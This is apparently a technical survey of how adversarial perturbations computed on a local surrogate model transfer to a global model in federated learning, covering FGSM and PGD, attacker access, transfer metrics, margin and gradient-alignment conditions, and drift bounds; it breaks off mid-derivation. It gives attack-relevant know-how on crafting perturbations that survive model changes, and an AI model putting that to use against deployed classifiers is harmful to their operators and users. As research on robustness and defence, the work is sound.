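# Transfer of adversarial perturbations from a local surrogate to a global model: the evidence and the stability conditions

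## Surrogate models, global models and how transfer is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small, bounded change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the standard case, someone changes the pixel values of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier puts the photograph in the wrong class. A perturbation computed on one model, the surrogate, often fools another, the target. Researchers call this transfer. It matters in federated learning, where many participants train one shared model without pooling their data, because each participant may keep a local copy of the model, an old version of it, or some of its training data.

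### How gradient methods find a perturbation

A classifier has weights w and a loss L(w, x, y), a number that grows as the model's prediction for input x moves away from the correct label y. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed data, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss.

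Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(w, x, y))

Every pixel moves by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The effect can be explained with a linear model, whose output is the dot product of weights and input. If the input has n values and the weights have average size m, the perturbation shifts the output by ε·m·n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With ε = 8/255 (eight brightness levels out of 255) and an average weight of 0.01, the output moves by about 0.96, although no single pixel has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less because its contributions tend to cancel.

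Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(w, xᵢ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π pulls the result back inside the set of allowed perturbations whenever a step leaves it. That set is the size limit, or budget. Most studies cap the change to any single pixel; others cap the overall length of the change. Success rates from studies with different budgets are not comparable as they stand. Nor does a stronger attack on the surrogate guarantee a stronger one on the target: many-step perturbations can fit the surrogate's particular weights too closely to carry over.

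Both formulas need the model's weights. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attack as one made with little or none, though the attacker may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. In a transfer attack, an attacker who lacks full knowledge of the target runs a white-box method on a surrogate and then submits the result to the target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) singles out transfer among black-box methods because the attacker can prepare the input without interacting with the target.

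The main defence, adversarial training, adds perturbed inputs with their correct labels to the training data. Mądry and colleagues framed it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep this worst loss low. NIST counts adversarial training among three kinds of defence that have held up against stronger attacks. It usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unperturbed ("clean") inputs, and it takes a lot of computation because training has to keep generating new perturbations as the weights change.

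### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for phones, which hold some text and photos that their owners would not want to upload. The participants are called clients. Training proceeds in rounds, and round t runs as follows.

1. The server holds the global weights wₜ and picks a random fraction of the clients.
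2. It sends wₜ to each client it has picked.
3. Each client k starts from wₜ and trains on its own nₖ examples, in small batches and usually over several passes. A client with 600 examples, batches of 50 and five passes takes 60 gradient steps.
4. Each client returns its new weights wᵏₜ₊₁. The data stay where they are.
5. The server averages what it receives, and the result is the global model for the next round.

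The averaging rule, FedAvg, weights each client by its share of the n examples:

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wᵏₜ₊₁

If one client has 300 examples and another has 100, the first counts for three quarters of the average.

During the local steps the clients' models move away from the global one and from each other. They move further apart when the clients' data differ, say because one client has mostly photographs of cats and another mostly of lorries. This is data heterogeneity, or non-IID data. To limit the movement, Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, proposed FedProx. Each client minimises its ordinary loss Fₖ(w) plus a penalty:

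Fₖ(w) + (μ/2) · ‖w − wₜ‖²

The FedProx penalty grows with the squared distance between a client's weights and the global weights. If μ is zero and every client does the same amount of ordinary gradient training, FedProx reduces to FedAvg. FedProx was meant to help training converge, but it is also relevant to transfer because a large μ keeps each client's model close to the other clients' models.

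Clients can also run adversarial training during their local steps. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a 2019 survey, warned that this may be a poor fit for federations of phones, where each training example may pass through the model only a few times.

### What the attacker holds

The same survey noted that any malicious client may have the global model, because the server broadcasts it. An attacker with the current global model can compute the perturbation on the target itself, so the attack is white-box and doesn't depend on transfer. How often attackers have this access is disputed. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, object that a product such as Google's Gboard keyboard wraps the model in an app and encrypts the traffic, so a participant would have to break the app to read the weights stored on their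 own phone. These protections make access harder but don't rule it out, and they probably work better for a consumer app than for a federation of hospitals that run the training code themselves.

An attacker may instead hold **a locally trained or personalised version**. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, study a client that perturbs inputs on its own local model and passes them to other clients. In personalised federated learning, clients train together but each keeps a variant of the model suited to its own data. Two clients that each move a distance d from the same global weights can end up as much as 2d apart, so an attack on another client may have to transfer across a larger difference in weights than an attack on the global model.

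Xiong and colleagues also consider an attacking client that has left the federation. It holds **a global model from an earlier round**, or a local version of one, while the server's model has continued to train. The drift is then the net change over all the rounds in between. Ten rounds early in training, when the weights are changing fast, may produce more drift than a hundred near the end.

In the remaining case, the attacker has **only some of the training data**. Li, Gao and Wang assume that a group of clients behave normally throughout training, then pool their data and train a surrogate on it without knowing the target's weights. The surrogate and the target have some training data in common but have never shared a set of weights.

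These cases can overlap, since a departed client has both old weights and data. The usual labels of white-box, grey-box and black-box do not separate them reliably. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, call an attack by a participant white-box under FedAvg, grey-box under personalised training, and black-box where every client trains alone. Xiong and colleagues call their attacker black-box in the threat description and grey-box in the experimental setup.

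### Three measures and what they count

Adversarial accuracy is the share of perturbed inputs that the target still classifies correctly. Lower means a stronger attack.

Attack success rate has no standard definition. Wang and colleagues, who say the field lacks a standard way to evaluate transfer, use the target's error rate on all perturbed inputs. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also measures success over the whole dataset, but adds a version divided by the success rate of a white-box attack on the same target, so that the surrogate is not rated poorly just because the target resists all attacks. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only inputs that the target classified correctly before the attack, which excludes the target's ordinary mistakes. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) counts an attack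 as successful only if both the surrogate and the target are wrong.

Transfer rate is narrower still. Li, Gao and Wang define it as the share of perturbed inputs that fool the target, counting only inputs that fooled the surrogate and that both models classified correctly before the perturbation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had already used the name in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* for nearly the same measure, without requiring the target to classify the clean input correctly, although Li, Gao and Wang present theirs as new.

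Suppose an attacker perturbs 100 inputs, 90 of which the target classifies correctly when they are clean. The perturbation fools the surrogate on 40 inputs that the surrogate had classified correctly. The target had classified 35 of those 40 correctly, and it now gets 28 of the 35 wrong. It gets the other five wrong both before and after the perturbation. On the remaining 60 inputs, the perturbation changes neither model's answer. The target gets five of these 60 wrong, and the surrogate also gets three of those five wrong. Suppose also that a white-box attack on the target would leave it wrong on 95 of the 100 inputs.

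| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate | 28 of 35 | 80% |
| Transfer rate, without the check on the target's clean answer | 33 of 40 | 82.5% |
| Attack success rate, inputs the target first got right | 28 of 90 | 31% |
| Attack success rate, all inputs | 38 of 100 | 38% |
| Attack success rate, both models wrong | 36 of 100 | 36% |
| Attack success rate, relative to white-box success | 38 ÷ 95 | 40% |
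| Adversarial accuracy | 62 of 100 | 62% |

The 80% transfer rate and the 62% accuracy are both correct, although the first makes the target seem close to collapse and the second makes it seem mostly reliable. The attack works on fewer than half the inputs on the surrogate, but the perturbations that succeed there usually succeed on the target too. The transfer rate is therefore useful to an attacker who can test perturbations on the surrogate and discard the failures. For the operator of the target, who wants to know how many answers will be wrong, the relevant comparison is between the 38 errors under attack and the ten that the model makes anyway.

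Low clean accuracy in the target distorts all of these measures. Suppose a classifier answers "cat" whatever the input, and is tested on ten equally common classes. Its clean and adversarial accuracy are both 10%, because no perturbation can change its answer, so comparing the two makes it look perfectly robust. Its transfer rate is zero, but its attack success rate over all inputs is 90%, entirely from errors the attack did not cause. The problem is milder in real models. On one image dataset, Kim and colleagues found that clients training alone averaged 0.38 clean accuracy and 0.33 under attack from one another. It is doubtful that the difference of 0.05 measures the effect of the attack, because the clean figure comes from the victim's data and the other from the attacker's.

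Counting only the inputs that the target first classified correctly removes its ordinary errors, but a poor classifier can still look robust, as the cat classifier's score of zero shows. Kurakin and colleagues measured robustness as the ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy, and the cat classifier would get a perfect score on that too. A better remedy is to compare models with similar clean accuracy. Li, Gao and Wang do this by stopping each model's training when it reaches about the same clean accuracy, so that neither looks more robust just because it classified fewer clean inputs correctly.

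Xiong and colleagues define transferability as the gap between the surrogate's loss and the target's loss on the same perturbed input. A smaller gap means better transfer. This definition suits proofs because losses, unlike error counts, vary smoothly with the weights. But the gap is also small when a perturbation fails on both models, so it is informative only when the attack has worked on the surrogate. Even then, the gap can be large when both models are wrong but one is more confident in its error.

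### Stability conditions and the three factors

For transfer, a stability condition is a requirement on drift, model smoothness or attack strength under which a perturbation that fools the surrogate still fools the changed model. Roughly, the perturbation has to exceed what is needed to fool the surrogate by more than the drift can undo. The phrase has no standard definition, and related papers use "stability" differently. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) and *Understanding Generalization of Federated Learning* (2024) use it for how much a trained model would change if its training data changed slightly, which helps to bound the error on new data. The FedProx paper uses it to mean that training converges without large swings. Stability in either of these senses does not establish whether a perturbation made against an earlier model still works on the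 current one.

The similarity between the surrogate and the target depends on three factors. Data overlap is the number of training examples they share or, failing that, how similar their data are. Parameter drift is the distance between their weights. Shared initialization is whether both models began training from the same weights, random or pretrained.

Drift between two models' weights is hard to interpret unless both started from the same weights. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, in which case their weights will be far apart even though every perturbation transfers perfectly. McMahan and colleagues found a related effect when they averaged the weights of pairs of digit classifiers trained on separate data. The averaged model was better than either original when the pair had started from the same random weights, but bad when they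 had started from different ones. FedAvg gives all clients in a round the same starting weights.

In a working federation, the three factors also tend to vary together. A client in the current round has just started from the global weights, has had little time to drift from them, and has helped train the shared model on its own data. If its perturbations transfer well, it is impossible to tell from the success rate alone which of the three was responsible.

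## Theory: when a perturbation survives a change in the weights

When the surrogate misclassifies a perturbed input, that input lies on the wrong side of the surrogate's decision boundary, the surface where the model switches from one answer to another. Changing the weights moves the boundary. Whether the perturbation still works depends on how far past the original boundary the input lies and how far the boundary moves near the input.

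### The margin condition

Take a classifier with two classes and write s(w, x) for its score on input x, positive for the correct class and negative for the wrong one. The surrogate has weights w and gives the perturbed input x′ a score of −M, where the margin M is a positive number. Assume that moving the weights by a distance d changes the score at x′ by at most L·d. A target with weights w′ then gives x′ a score of

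s(w′, x′) ≤ −M + L · ‖w′ − w‖

which stays negative as long as

‖w′ − w‖ < M / L.

The attack therefore still works after any drift shorter than M/L. L is a Lipschitz constant and must hold for every set of weights within that distance of w, so a value measured only at w gives an estimate of the safe drift rather than a guarantee.

With more than two classes, the relevant score is the output for the correct class minus the output for the wrong class that the surrogate predicted. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove a version for any number of classes. Their L limits the change in the output vector as a whole. Because one output can rise while another falls, the gap between two outputs can change by up to √2 times as much. The prediction therefore cannot change while the drift is below M/(√2·L), where M is the predicted class's lead over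 the runner-up. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer needs only a weaker condition, because the prediction may move from one wrong class to another.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because L describes the most damaging direction of drift and most drift points elsewhere. Some very large changes in the weights have no effect, such as reordering a network's internal units. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) gives the further example of rotating the internal representation and adjusting the final layer to match. Input perturbations still transfer perfectly, but a perturbation added to the internal representation does not. After a random rotation, its effect averages zero, and with 1,000 internal dimensions it typically keeps about 3% of its original strength, with either sign.

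### A linear example

For a linear model with score w·x, we can check the condition by hand. Let w = (3, 4) and x = (1, 1), so the clean score is 7, and let the attacker have a budget of 2, meaning that the change to x can have length at most 2. The score falls fastest when the input moves directly against w, so the best perturbation is −2 · (3, 4)/5 = (−1.2, −1.6). The perturbed input is (−0.2, −0.6), and its score is −3.

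If the weights change by Δ, the score at x′ changes by Δ·x′, which is at most the length of Δ times L, the length of x′. Here L is √0.4, or about 0.63. With a margin of M = 3, the attack survives any Δ shorter than M/L, or about 4.74.

| Target weights | Drift from (3, 4) | Clean score | Perturbed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | −3 |
| (1.5, −0.5) | 4.74 | 1 | 0 |
| (7.5, 2.5) | 4.74 | 10 | −3 |
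| (4.5, 8.5) | 4.74 | 13 | −6 |
| (30, 40) | 45 | 70 | −30 |

Three of these targets are equally far from the surrogate. The drift to (1.5, −0.5) points along x′ and brings the perturbed score to the boundary, so a longer drift in that direction makes the attack fail. The drift to (7.5, 2.5) is at right angles to x′ and leaves the perturbed score unchanged. The drift to (4.5, 8.5) points opposite to x′ and doubles the margin. In the last row, the target's weights are ten times the surrogate's, so the two models make the same decision on every input, although the drift is more than nine times the guaranteed distance.

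A transfer rate counts only inputs that the target classified correctly before they were perturbed, so the clean input must also be checked. Its score changes by at most √2 per unit of drift and therefore stays positive for any drift below 4.95. The target thus classifies the clean input correctly and the perturbed one incorrectly when the drift is within 4.74.

A larger budget allows more safe drift, but with diminishing returns. A budget of 1.4 only just reaches the boundary and tolerates no drift. A budget of 1.5 tolerates a drift of 2.24, a budget of 2 tolerates 4.74, and a budget of 3 tolerates 4.96. The tolerated drift can never exceed 5, the length of w, because a drift of that length could set both weights to zero. Most of the gain comes from going somewhat past the boundary. This fits the method of *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), which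 uses the whole budget to make the surrogate as confident as possible in its error, because attacks that stop just past the boundary were already known to transfer less well.

### The guaranteed drift in a neural network

In a linear model, L is the length of the perturbed input. In a deep network, it depends on all the layers, and a bound that covers every network of a given shape is very large. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives one that grows exponentially with depth. For a small network with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 units, a single output and no weight larger than 1, the output can change under this bound by about 240 billion times the largest change in any weight. A perturbation with a margin of 1 would then be guaranteed to survive only if no weight changed by more than about four trillionths.

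Evans and Tanner get a far more useful figure by estimating L for one input at the network's actual weights. They took ResNet18, an image classifier, and compressed it by pruning, which here meant setting a growing share of its weights to zero. The prediction they followed had a margin of 2.55, and L was about 564, so their condition covered drift up to about 0.003. The prediction was unchanged at a drift of 0.073 and had flipped at 0.091, so the real limit was between 23 and 29 times the estimated safe distance. They had trained this model so that pruning would change its answer on such inputs, which means pruning moves the weights in an unusually damaging direction. Ordinary training might have to move the weights further to flip the prediction, but a single input is weak evidence for any general ratio.

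Evans and Tanner derive the smallest change to a single layer that produces a given output exactly, provided that the later layers are invertible near the current output. In the linear example, their formula gives (−1.5, −4.5), the drift that took the weights to (1.5, −0.5). They tested the formula on a five-layer network by training one layer at a time to flip an answer while changing as little as possible. In the fourth layer, the predicted minimum was 0.104 and the smallest successful change was 0.110. In a second experiment, on a ten-layer linear network, however, spreading the change over more layers reduced the total distance required. Federated training normally changes every layer, so a one-layer minimum overstates the drift that a perturbation is sure to survive.

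### Gradient alignment

The margin condition treats the target as a disturbed copy of the surrogate. A different calculation compares the two models directly and works even when their weights have nothing in common. Demontis and colleagues start from the target's loss at the perturbed input and approximate it by a straight line:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + δ · g_target

where g_target is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input. The attacker doesn't know g_target and follows the surrogate's gradient instead. If the budget ε limits the length of the perturbation, the best choice on the surrogate is δ = ε · g_surrogate / ‖g_surrogate‖. Substituting it gives

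increase in target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g_target‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would have cos θ = 1, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that carries over. If the budget limits each pixel separately, the increase is ε times the sum of the target's gradient entries, each counted as positive where the surrogate's gradient has the same sign and negative where it has the opposite one.

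In the linear example, the approximation is exact when the loss is the negative of the score. For the target (7.5, 2.5), the gradient has length 7.91 and the cosine is 0.82, so the score falls by 2 × 7.91 × 0.82 = 13, from 10 to −3. For (1.5, −0.5), the length is 1.58 and the cosine is 0.32, so the score falls by only 1, from 1 to 0.

An attack can succeed despite a low cosine if its budget is large enough. In a linear model, an attacker with eight times the budget a white-box attack needs can succeed with any cosine above one eighth. Perturbations much smaller than the budgets researchers usually allow fool many undefended image classifiers, so even attacks from poorly aligned surrogates can fool them.

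The size of the drift limits how far alignment can fall. The gradient of a linear model is its weight vector, up to sign, so a drift of length d turns the gradient furthest when the new weights are at right angles to the drift. The cosine is then √(1 − d²/‖w‖²). With weights of length 5, a drift of 4.74 can reduce the cosine to 0.32 but no further. The target (1.5, −0.5) has exactly this cosine, so the drift that undoes the attack is also the drift of that length that turns the gradient furthest. The same formula holds in a deep network if d stands for the change in the input gradient, but the effect of a given weight drift on that gradient has to be measured or bounded separately.

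Demontis and colleagues tested their analysis on older and smaller models than those now in use, including support vector machines, random forests and networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. In the test on handwritten eights and nines, they trained the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on 5,900 different ones. Attacks succeeded more often when the surrogate's gradients pointed closer to the target's. Simpler, more strongly regularised targets had smaller input gradients and were harder to attack. Simpler surrogates, however, produced more successful attacks. Their loss varied less across resampled training sets, so a perturbation was less likely to depend on the quirks of one training set.

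The cosine describes a perturbation that follows the surrogate's gradient, and other perturbations can behave quite differently. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, work out when a perturbation can flip one linear model without changing another's score at all. Their second model is the true rule that assigns the labels, but the geometry is the same for two trained models. Such a perturbation exists when

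ε · ‖w⊥‖ ≥ |w · x|

where w⊥ is the part of the first model's weights at right angles to the second's. With w = (3, 4) and the target (1.5, −0.5), a budget of 1.48 is enough. With the target (7.5, 2.5) it takes 2.46, so within a budget of 2 every perturbation that fools the surrogate must also change that target's score.

In high dimensions, a perturbation that flips one model's prediction but not the other's is almost always available unless the two models are perfectly aligned. For two linear models with a cosine of 0.9 between their weights, 3,072 input values and random Gaussian data, the formula of Vilucchio and colleagues implies that a perturbation about 8% as long as a typical input can do this on 95% of inputs. A perturbation of the same length along the first model's gradient would move the second model's score by about four standard deviations, enough to flip its prediction on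 nearly every input. Similar models therefore share the perturbations that gradient methods tend to find, but each also has many that don't affect the other. A many-step attack that fits details of the surrogate's weights may drift towards perturbations that work only on the surrogate.

### Bounds from gradient similarity and smoothness

The straight-line approximation holds near the clean input, but the attack moves away from that input. Two models could have perpendicular gradients at the clean input and nearly identical boundaries a short distance away. *TRS* (Yang et al., 2021) therefore adds a smoothness assumption. A model is β-smooth if its input gradient changes by at most β per unit of movement in the input. The approximation error is then at most βε²/2, and alignment at the clean input is informative about alignment across the whole budget.

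Yang and colleagues prove a lower and an upper bound on transfer. In the versions given here, the attacker wants a particular wrong label. A perturbation transfers if both models classify the clean input correctly and give the perturbed input the attacker's label. The bounds therefore apply to the share of all inputs for which this happens, whereas a transfer rate is a share of only the perturbations that already worked on the surrogate.

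The upper bound assumes that both models are β-smooth and have input gradients no longer than B. It reads

Pr(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / ( ℓ_min − εB · (1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε² )

provided that the denominator is positive. Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two models' average losses on clean inputs, ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives the attacker's label on any clean input, and S_max is the largest cosine between the two gradients over all inputs and labels. Suppose both average losses are 0.1, ℓ_min is 4, B is 1 and β is 0.1. With a budget of 1, the bound is 10.5% for perfectly aligned gradients and 9.1% for perpendicular ones, so alignment hardly matters. With a budget of 1.8, perpendicular gradients give 33%, while aligned gradients give a figure above 100%, which rules nothing out. The bound is informative mainly for budgets so small that the attack would struggle on the surrogate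 as well.

The lower bound uses S, the smallest cosine over all inputs and labels. In the case most favourable to the attacker, where the attack always works on the surrogate and neither model errs on clean inputs, it simplifies to

Pr(transfer) ≥ ( c₂ − c₁ − ε√(2 − 2S) ) / ( c₂ + ε ).

The constants c₁ for the surrogate and c₂ for the target are based on the difference between the loss on the attacker's label before the attack and the lowest loss on any label after it. Each is this difference divided by the length of the gradient, with an allowance for curvature. Yang and colleagues conclude from the formula that transfer becomes more certain as gradients align, and the bound does rise with S.

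However, when its denominator is positive, the formula never guarantees that any perturbation will transfer. For any input on which the attack fools the surrogate, let u₁ and u₂ be the two models' gradients there, scaled to length 1. The definitions and the smoothness assumption imply that c₁ is at least u₁·δ and c₂ is at most u₂·δ. So c₂ − c₁ is at most ε times the distance between u₁ and u₂, and that distance is at most √(2 − 2S). The numerator can therefore never be positive. Clean errors and failures on the surrogate lower the bound further.

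Their experiments give better support for the claim that smoothness matters alongside alignment. They trained groups of models on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and attacked each group as a whole with 50-step PGD. At a budget of 0.01 per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a group trained only to have perpendicular gradients kept 0% of its accuracy. A group also trained to be smooth around each input kept 50.5%. The attack was white-box, so the results are indirect evidence about transfer between separate models.

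*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) described the theory of transfer as limited, and later work has mostly refined these ideas. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) rewrites the upper bound so that each model has its own smoothness and gradient limit, which suits a federation where only some clients use adversarial training. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) replaces the single surrogate and target with two populations of models. If a perturbation works across the surrogate population, its expected loss on the target population is bounded by a term for how differently the two populations respond to perturbed inputs, plus a constant. An attacker who has kept several old versions of a global model has something like a surrogate population. The bound avoids the problem with distances between weights,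 but the attacker cannot compute the difference in response without access to the target, and that difference is close to the quantity they wanted to predict.

### From shared data to drift

Data overlap affects the margin condition only through the drift it allows. The link between overlap and drift comes from a theory developed to explain why trained models work on new data. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) compares two training runs whose datasets, of n examples each, differ in one example. Both runs start from the same weights and pick examples in the same order. The step size at step t is αₜ, and G is the largest norm of the loss gradient with respect to the weights.

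At each step there are two possibilities. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs pick an example they share. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth and the steps are small enough, such a step cannot push the two sets of weights further apart. With probability 1/n, the runs pick the example on which they differ. Each then moves by at most αₜG, so the distance between them grows by at most 2αₜG. Adding up the expected growth gives

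expected distance ≤ (2G/n) · Σ αₜ.

With 50,000 examples, G = 1, a step size of 0.01 and ten passes through the data, one example at a time, the step sizes add up to 5,000 and the expected distance between the two runs is at most 0.2. If a perturbation survives any drift shorter than 1, the chance that the drift reaches 1 is at most 20%. With k differing examples instead of one, the same argument multiplies the bound on the expected distance by k. Five differing examples raise it to 1, which no longer rules out failure. If half the data differ, the bound is 5,000. Neither run can move further than 5,000 from the common start, so the two can never be more than 10,000 apart, whatever their data. The bound is half that limit, but both are far too large to show that the perturbation survives.

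Two runs that share half their data may end up close together. The proof cannot establish this because it assumes that every differing example pushes the runs directly apart, whereas examples from similar sources will often push them the same way. If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, Hardt and colleagues obtain a limit of 2G/(γn), which does not grow with the number of steps. With γ = 0.01, that limit is 0.004 for one differing example but still 100 for 25,000.

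Neural network losses are not convex, so even when both runs pick the same example, a step can multiply the distance between them by up to 1 + αβ, where β now measures how fast the gradient changes with the weights. With α = 0.01 and β = 10, sixty steps could enlarge an early difference about 300-fold. Hardt and colleagues get a useful bound for this case only by shrinking the step size in proportion to 1/t. They also show that weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, reduces the growth factor. The FedProx penalty has the same effect.

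The proof assumes a shared start, so the initial distance between the models' weights is zero. In the convex case, starting from different weights adds the initial distance to the bound, but in a neural network that distance may grow during training. The proof also assumes that both models see examples in the same order, which two real clients would not do. Their short training partly compensates for this. A client that takes 60 steps of size 0.01 with gradient norms of at most 1 cannot move more than 0.6 from the global weights, even if it shares no data with other clients and its loss is not convex. Over a single round, the number and size of the steps can therefore limit drift where data overlap offers no useful guarantee. Li and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues include such features of federated training in their own bounds.

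### Guarantees for explanations that must outlast retraining

A bank that refuses a loan can give the applicant a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the decision, for example an income higher by a certain amount. The applicant may need months to act on it, and by then the bank may have retrained its model. Mathematically, the applicant and the attacker have the same problem, which is to keep an input that has crossed one model's boundary across it after the weights change. The main difference is that an applicant can aim well past the boundary by making a larger change, while an attacker's perturbation has a fixed size limit.

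Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, drop the limit on weight drift, because retraining can move the weights a long way and barely alter the predictions. They treat the new model as random and assume that its output at any input equals the old model's on average. They also assume that it varies little on realistic inputs and that no model's output changes by more than γ per unit of change in the input. To score an explanation x′, they draw k random points around it with variance σ² in each feature and compute

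R = average over the points xᵢ of [ m(xᵢ) − γ · ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ]

where m is the old model's output, between 0 and 1, and 0.5 is enough for approval. The new model's output at x′ is at least R − ε with probability at least

1 − exp( −kε² / (8 · (γ_m + γ)² · σ²) )

where γ_m is the old model's own limit on change per unit of input. Here ε is a tolerance rather than an attack budget. If R − ε is at least 0.5, the explanation very probably remains valid.

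With 1,000 points, σ² = 0.01, both limits equal to 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the probability of failure is below one in a trillion. But the random points lie about 0.1 · √d from x′, where d is the number of features. With 25 features the penalty is about 0.5, so R cannot exceed 0.5 by any useful amount even if the old model is completely confident. For a small colour image with 3,072 values the penalty is about 5.5. The theorem also assumes a large part of what one would want to prove, which is that the particular new model agrees with the old one, on average over the neighbourhood of x′, to within less than half the tolerance.

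The assumption that the models agree on average is doubtful for attacks, since an attacker picks x′ because the surrogate is badly wrong there. Some of that error is specific to the surrogate's training run, so retrained models will tend to be less wrong at the same point.

In their experiments, Hamman and colleagues replaced γ · ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ with the observed difference between the old model's outputs, a version that the theorem does not cover. They trained 50 new networks for each type of change. On a dataset of home-equity loans, the explanations closest to the original input remained valid in only 13.5% of cases when the new networks started from different random weights. Explanations adjusted to score well on their measure remained valid in 98.5% of cases, but lay about 2.6 times as far from the original input. Also removing 1% of the training data made little further difference, with validity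 at 13.5% for the closest explanations and 98.2% for the adjusted ones. When distance was measured as the sum of the changes to all features, removing the data lowered the validity of the closest explanations from 38.8% to 35.2%. Most of the loss of validity thus came with the new starting weights, although they did not test removing data with the starting weights fixed, and 1% is a small change.

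They also prove that, for any explanation x′, someone can deliberately construct a model that agrees with the old one almost everywhere but differs at x′. This doesn't contradict the margin condition, because the new model's weights must be at least M/L away from the old ones. So a guarantee based on ordinary retraining doesn't protect an attacker if the operator discovers the perturbed input and trains the model to resist it.

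A guarantee for small weight changes may be of little use after retraining. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested eight methods against eight kinds of model change on four datasets. One method, APΔS, guarantees validity with high probability when the weights shift randomly within a set range. On a breast-cancer dataset, 94% of its explanations survived such shifts, but only 11% survived retraining from new random weights. The shifts changed 0.95% of the models' predictions on average, while retraining from new random weights changed 4.57% and training on a random resample of the data changed 4.92%. The method with the most durable explanations never fell below 99.4% validity, but at its strictest setting its explanations were also the furthest from the original inputs on every dataset.

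Finding the exact safe range is also hard. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) shows that computing whether an explanation survives every plausible weight change is NP-complete, which practically rules out an exact method for large networks. The paper estimates the answer probabilistically instead. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) uses a Bayesian model, which represents uncertainty about its own predictions, and looks for explanations with high confidence and low variance. These play much the same roles as a large M and a small L. An attacker could look for perturbations with the same two properties, but only among those within the budget.

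## Theory: bounds derived for federated learning

Two papers derive bounds on transfer from the details of federated training, such as the number of local steps and the differences between clients' data. Xiong and colleagues give an upper bound on the difference in loss between two clients' models on the same perturbed input. This bound holds after two corrections, but it is loose. Li, Gao and Wang give a lower bound on the gradient alignment between a centrally trained surrogate and a federated target, but their proof is faulty.

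### The loss gap between two clients

The theorem of Xiong and colleagues concerns an attacker A and a victim V who train under FedProx in the same round. The attacker computes the perturbed input x′ on its own weights. If the loss changes by at most ι per unit of change in the weights, then

|loss(w_A, x′) − loss(w_V, x′)| ≤ ι · ‖w_A − w_V‖

and it remains to limit the distance between the two sets of weights. The argument closely follows Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, who compared a federated model with one trained on the pooled data.

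Both clients start from the global weights w₀. At each local step, client k makes the update

w ← w − η · [ Σ_c p_k(c) · g_c(w) + μ · (w − w₀) ]

where η is the step size, p_k(c) is the share of the client's examples in class c, g_c is the average loss gradient for that class, and μ is the strength of the FedProx penalty. When we subtract one client's update from the other's, w₀ cancels, and three effects on the distance remain:

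- The penalty multiplies the distance by 1 − ημ.
- The clients evaluate their gradients at different weights. If no class gradient changes by more than γ per unit of weight change, this adds at most ηγ times the current distance.
- The clients weight the classes differently. This adds at most ηGD, where G is the length of the largest class gradient and D is the sum over classes of |p_V(c) − p_A(c)|.

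One step therefore turns a distance d into at most b·d + ηGD, with b = 1 − ημ + ηγ. The distance is zero at the start of the round, so after m steps

‖w_A − w_V‖ ≤ ηGD · (1 + b + b² + … + bᵐ⁻¹).

The data distance D is 0 between two clients with the same class mix and 2 between two clients with no class in common. If one client has 60% cats and 40% lorries and the other has the reverse, D is 0.4.

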